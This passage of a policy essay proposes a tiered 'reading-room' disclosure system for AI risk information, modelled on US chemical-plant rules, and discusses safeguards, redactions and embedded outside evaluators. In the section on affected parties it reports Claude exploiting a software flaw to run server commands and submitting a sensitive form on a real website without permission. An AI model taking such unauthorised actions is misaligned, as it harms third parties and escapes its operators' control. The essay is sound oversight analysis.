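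A plant owner cannot control a gas cloud once it is released, so the government had to control who saw the information. Developers of hosted models can still stop a misuser who has the information, which weakens the case for hiding general facts about the danger. But this holds only if the developers' checks work. During the 11-month gap, the contractors were using models without the biological filters, and no log of the alerts existed.

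### Reducing the hazard

The waterworks can reduce the danger by buying smaller cylinders. An AI developer can reduce it by delaying a model, limiting who uses it, training it to refuse risky requests, or sending those requests to a less capable model. For example, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections.

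Showing that publicity caused these changes is harder. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra in early August and released the model four weeks later, but the company had just had a serious security incident and would have had its own reasons for caution. The plants that reduced their chemicals when the federal programme began may also have had other reasons.

The water studies suggested another mechanism, in which owners learn something by preparing the information. But a company can miss a risk this way if it chooses what its report covers, as Anthropic did. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that the company's February 2026 risk report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, although the bioweapons filters there were off at the time. Anthropic discovered in April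 that the filters were off. EPA's rules, by contrast, require an owner to consider every process that holds more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical.

The August report also left things out. Its table of contents includes a section on redactions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is public only in redacted form. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal documents and asked it to review the section on whether models might act against the company's intentions. The model judged the section broadly honest but objected that it left out the most informative incident. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and ordinary readers could not have known on their own that anything was missing. The executive summaries of chemical plans had the same weakness.

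Unlike a smaller cylinder, most AI safeguards also leave the hazard in place. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different levels of protection, and Anthropic offers the less restricted version only through its trusted access programmes and a security product. In EPA's terms, the filters are active safeguards, like a shut-off valve, so they would not shorten the worst-case distance. A developer can also loosen them after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also help weapons makers.

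That may have been a sensible change, since blocking harmless research has drawbacks. But a reader who knew only the model's threshold would not have noticed the change. To follow the danger from an AI model, the public would need to know both what the model can do without safeguards and what its current safeguards allow. A developer can change those safeguards at any time. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it loses control of the safeguards, because other people can remove them from their own copies.

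## What would a reading-room system for AI risk information look like?

By December 2026, most of the 1999 Act's tiers had some counterpart in AI. California required developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, government institutes tested some models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had begun letting outside researchers work inside their offices. The reading room, where any member of the public may see more than the company has published, still had no counterpart.

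For a single dangerous-capability evaluation, the chemical tiers would translate roughly as follows.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they could see | What they could copy | What they could say publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Results, size and design of the tests, reasons for the judgement, current safeguards | Everything | Anything |
| Supervised reading | Anyone with identification | The longer report, without test tasks, methods or unfixed weaknesses | Handwritten notes | Anything in their notes |
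| Affected parties | People who must repair or respond, such as software maintainers | Details of the danger to them | Whatever the repair requires | That a problem exists, and the details once they have fixed it |
| Officials | Safety, health and security agencies | The whole report | Copies for official use | The main facts, in their own words |
| Approved researchers | People whom an independent body admits | The whole report, the test data and, where necessary, the model | Data inside a secure system | Their methods, conclusions and disagreements with the developer |
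| Developer | The company itself | Everything | Everything | Its own results, except instructions that would help an attacker |

### The public summary

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires part of the disclosure in the first row. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, and may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

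Congress named the sections of a risk management plan that officials had to restrict. SB 53 instead gives developers a list of reasons for redaction and lets them decide which passages to redact. "Trade secrets" is a broad reason, because a company's testing methods may be both commercially valuable and necessary for an outsider to judge the results.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give regulators a full report on a model, and to publish a summary if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither gives the public a way to read what a company leaves out of its published documents.

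### A room open to anyone

The monthly limit in the second row transfers worst to AI. A limit of ten plants a month slows down someone who wants to copy 15,000 records, each of which reveals little. But only a few companies produce the most important AI reports, so one visitor could read them all within the limit, and a single paragraph might contain the only sensitive fact.

Identity checks would also do little to keep out rival developers, who are among the readers developers most want to exclude. The checks might deter a terrorist, but a rival's employee could show a driving licence and take notes back to work. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that even evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors.

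If a company would let such a visitor read something and write it down, it could nearly always put the same thing on its website. The main exception is bulky material, such as records of what AI agents did over several days. Most lines may be harmless, but the company would have to check all of them for customers' data and security details before publishing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July 2026 agent incident as saying they had so much to read that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". Paper would be useless for records this long, so the reading room would need screens that let visitors search the files but not download them.

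### People the danger reaches

A federal reading room must show residents the analysis for any plant whose worst case reaches their district. Although AI models have no equivalent district, particular incidents have victims, and Anthropic's handling of one set of incidents already resembles tiered disclosure. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic left the organizations unnamed, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the public got less detail. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified each of those agencies and briefed the White House.

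An agency that gets such a notice can repair its website, while the public learns what kind of mistake the models make. But this depends on the company noticing the incident and deciding to tell the victim, whereas a resident near a chemical plant can ask to see the plant's worst-case scenario without waiting for the owner to make contact.

An AI version could borrow from EPA's address check. An organization would prove that it controls a website, submit the address, and learn whether a developer's records show that one of the developer's models acted on that site without permission. Without the proof of control, an attacker could use the service to find sites with weak security. The answer would cover only incidents the developer had detected.

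### Officials

SB 53 also creates an official tier for accidents. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office or the attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

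That exemption is wider than the one for chemical plants. The 1999 Act withheld the consequence analyses from people who made freedom-of-information requests but left the accident histories open to them. California exempts the accident report itself. A closer copy of the 1999 Act would exempt only the passages that describe an unfixed weakness or a dangerous method.

Officials have depended mostly on companies' cooperation to evaluate AI models before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early and final versions of its o3 model to the US and UK government institutes and to several private testers. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Officials could therefore learn a good deal, but the company decided how much of it to publish. State emergency officials, by contrast, can get the analysis of any chemical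 plant in their state without the owner's consent.

### Approved researchers

EPA never seems to have set up the tier of access for researchers that Congress ordered in 1999. AI developers have set one up without a law requiring it, and each developer sets the terms for the researchers it admits.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff with company computers, office space and internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic may require redactions in predefined categories, and METR may criticize them |
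| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six staff for four months | OpenAI may request redactions, and must confirm what its employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models that it uses only internally |
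| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Three researchers for six days, over three visits | OpenAI redacted non-public information |

All five outside groups test AI models or study their risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access at Anthropic, with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, alone at the top and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, at the bottom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose them.

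OpenAI's terms are tighter. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

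Altman's critics are right about the pledge, but these researchers can still publish conclusions about a named company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal. The 1999 Act would have barred approved researchers from republishing what they received.

The July investigation shows how much the length of access matters. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for an examination of only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit. A report based on the first two days would have relied on incomplete records, and its readers might never have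 known.

Even when reviewers have the right to publish their conclusions, readers may have little to check. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and in November it concluded that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

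Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. That argument is plausible, but a company would want to hide the same details from competitors anyway, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Only someone who had seen the redacted passages could tell how many would speed up a rival.

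### The developer's right to publish

Chemical plants may publish their own analyses, and AI developers should have the same right. It should not cover unrepaired flaws in other people's software or working methods for extracting dangerous knowledge from a model. A plant that publishes its worst-case distance mainly affects its neighbours, whereas a developer that published a method for extracting biological knowledge could endanger people anywhere.

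The other limit concerns unreleased models. The sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential, so a tester may need the company's permission to disclose them until the model is on sale, which may never happen. Yet Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A reading-room system could treat a model as released, for disclosure purposes, once it has been in wide internal use for a few months.

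### One biological evaluation, tier by tier

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model helps people without specialist training to plan the production of a known biological agent. It recruits 40 volunteers. Twenty may use the internet, and the other twenty may also use the model with its safeguards removed. Expert graders pass 4 plans from the first group and 9 from the second. The developer also finds that the model helped most at one stage of the work, and that its filters miss a certain kind of request. (All of these details are invented.)

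**The public** reads on the company's website that the trial found "no statistically significant increase" and that the model is below the danger threshold. That is accurate. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 18 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small groups. A reader will probably conclude that the model is harmless and do nothing.

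A visitor to the reading room sees that the pass rate rose from 20 to 45 per cent. She can work out that the trial was too small to be reassuring, because with twenty people in each group it would miss a real effect of that size more often than not. She can then lawfully post "4 of 20 against 9 of 20" online the same evening. Since the figures help an attacker very little and the room only delays their release, the company might as well include them in a fuller public summary.

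**Affected parties** in this example include companies that make DNA to order and public-health laboratories. They would learn which kinds of order or outbreak deserve more attention, so the companies could tighten their screening and the laboratories could check that they have the right tests. They would agree not to publish the specifics, because a list of what screeners look for would help someone evade screening.

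**Officials** see everything, including the stage at which the model helps and the gap in the filters. They can test the model themselves and press the developer to repair the gap before release. Whether they could order a delay depends on the country, and in the United States they would mostly have to persuade the developer to wait.

**Approved researchers** get the graders' scores and supervised use of the model. They could repeat the trial with 100 people in each group. At that size, the same pass rates would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. They could then publish the finding that the model more than doubled the pass rate and that the threshold judgement was wrong, without printing any of the plans.

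**The developer** can correct its summary, raise the threshold assessment, or repeat the trial before anyone else does.

Biological evaluations already use parts of this system. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, and described the exercise in the system card. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in Anthropic's lowest tier, which has the weakest right to publish, even though it was reviewing the most dangerous subject. Anthropic said it would consider expanding that right after the review.

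Information about misuse can be disclosed in similar tiers. When Anthropic caught scientists using Claude for potentially dangerous biological work, it described the cases publicly but withheld the scientists' names in case some of the research was legitimate. It also shared its findings with governments and other companies (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

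### Rules drawn from the chemical record

Appointments and travel probably kept people away from the federal rooms. If readers may leave a room with notes, an online viewer with a login would reveal little more than the room does. Requiring travel makes sense for the most dangerous material, such as a model without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section headed "A secure, on-site environment", and Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices there.

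Limiting bulk copying from transcripts or lists of software flaws would do more good than capping the number of reports.

The agencies met the deadline for the reading-room rule, which had a penalty attached, but missed the one for the researchers' tier, which had none. An AI law could attach a penalty to the deadline for researcher access, so that if the government admitted no researchers within a year, developers would lose the right to redact the evaluations those researchers were supposed to read.

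A developer that chooses its own redactions has a conflict of interest. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes over redactions can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the complete report. That is better than leaving redactions to the legal department, but an outsider who could read the disputed passage and rule on it within weeks would be more convincing.

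Each year, whoever runs a reading-room system for AI should publish the number of applications, refusals and completed reports, and how long people waited. These figures should be real counts, not assumptions like EPA's. Transluce has promised something similar for its own project and will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

**Expiry.** OpenAI's sample contract ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which could cover much of the important information. Part 1400 has no end date. A restriction on information about a faulty filter could end when the developer repairs it. Information about biological methods may need protection for much longer, with a new public decision every few years on whether to renew it.

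To stop a narrow restriction from spreading to other information, as it did with the chemical plans, a law could list the restricted items, require everything else to stay on a public website, and allow removals only after public notice. Emergency removals could expire after 60 days.

### Objections

Critics could fairly say that such rooms look open but inform nobody, since the federal rooms have too few visitors to create public pressure. This objection is largely right about the tier open to anyone, but it is much weaker against the researchers' tier, because one reader can inform many others. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* brought METR's findings to a general audience in Utah, and ETV Bharat reported them in India.

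Most people will never want more than a summary, and summaries take little work to write, so a developer might argue that good public ones make a reading-room system unnecessary. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's August risk report, because METR read both the public and the private versions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator.

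The public sentence was therefore consistent with the company's best estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of the public sentence would hardly have guessed this, because a summary can get the main conclusion right without showing how close it was.

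Another fear is that any access will lead to leaks. Even careful organizations get attacked, and METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In one, attackers stole a key that let them use public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it reached that conclusion itself, with its consultants. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename. Developers have discussed barring people from working inside two companies at once, which seems a small burden. They have also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, but this could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

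Any leak should be compared with existing exposure, such as the 11 months in which Anthropic's contractors used models without biological filters. Six more researchers with company laptops add little to that exposure, although they may see more sensitive documents. The restricted chemical database does not seem to have become public, which is also mildly reassuring. The most dangerous details should still go to the fewest people, because a leaked weapon-making method cannot be withdrawn.

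The last objection is that experts are the useful readers, so the public tiers are a distraction. This is mostly right about who can use the details, but the experts depend on the companies. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required the company's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the group needed good relationships with companies, so it offered them a "silent exit" from the exercise, set a high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim.

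Financial ties can create similar pressure. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Expert readers would be more independent if the law gave them access that a company could not take away. The chemical rules gave ordinary visitors such access. A plant owner cannot refuse a reader, choose which pages she sees, or ask to approve what she writes afterwards.
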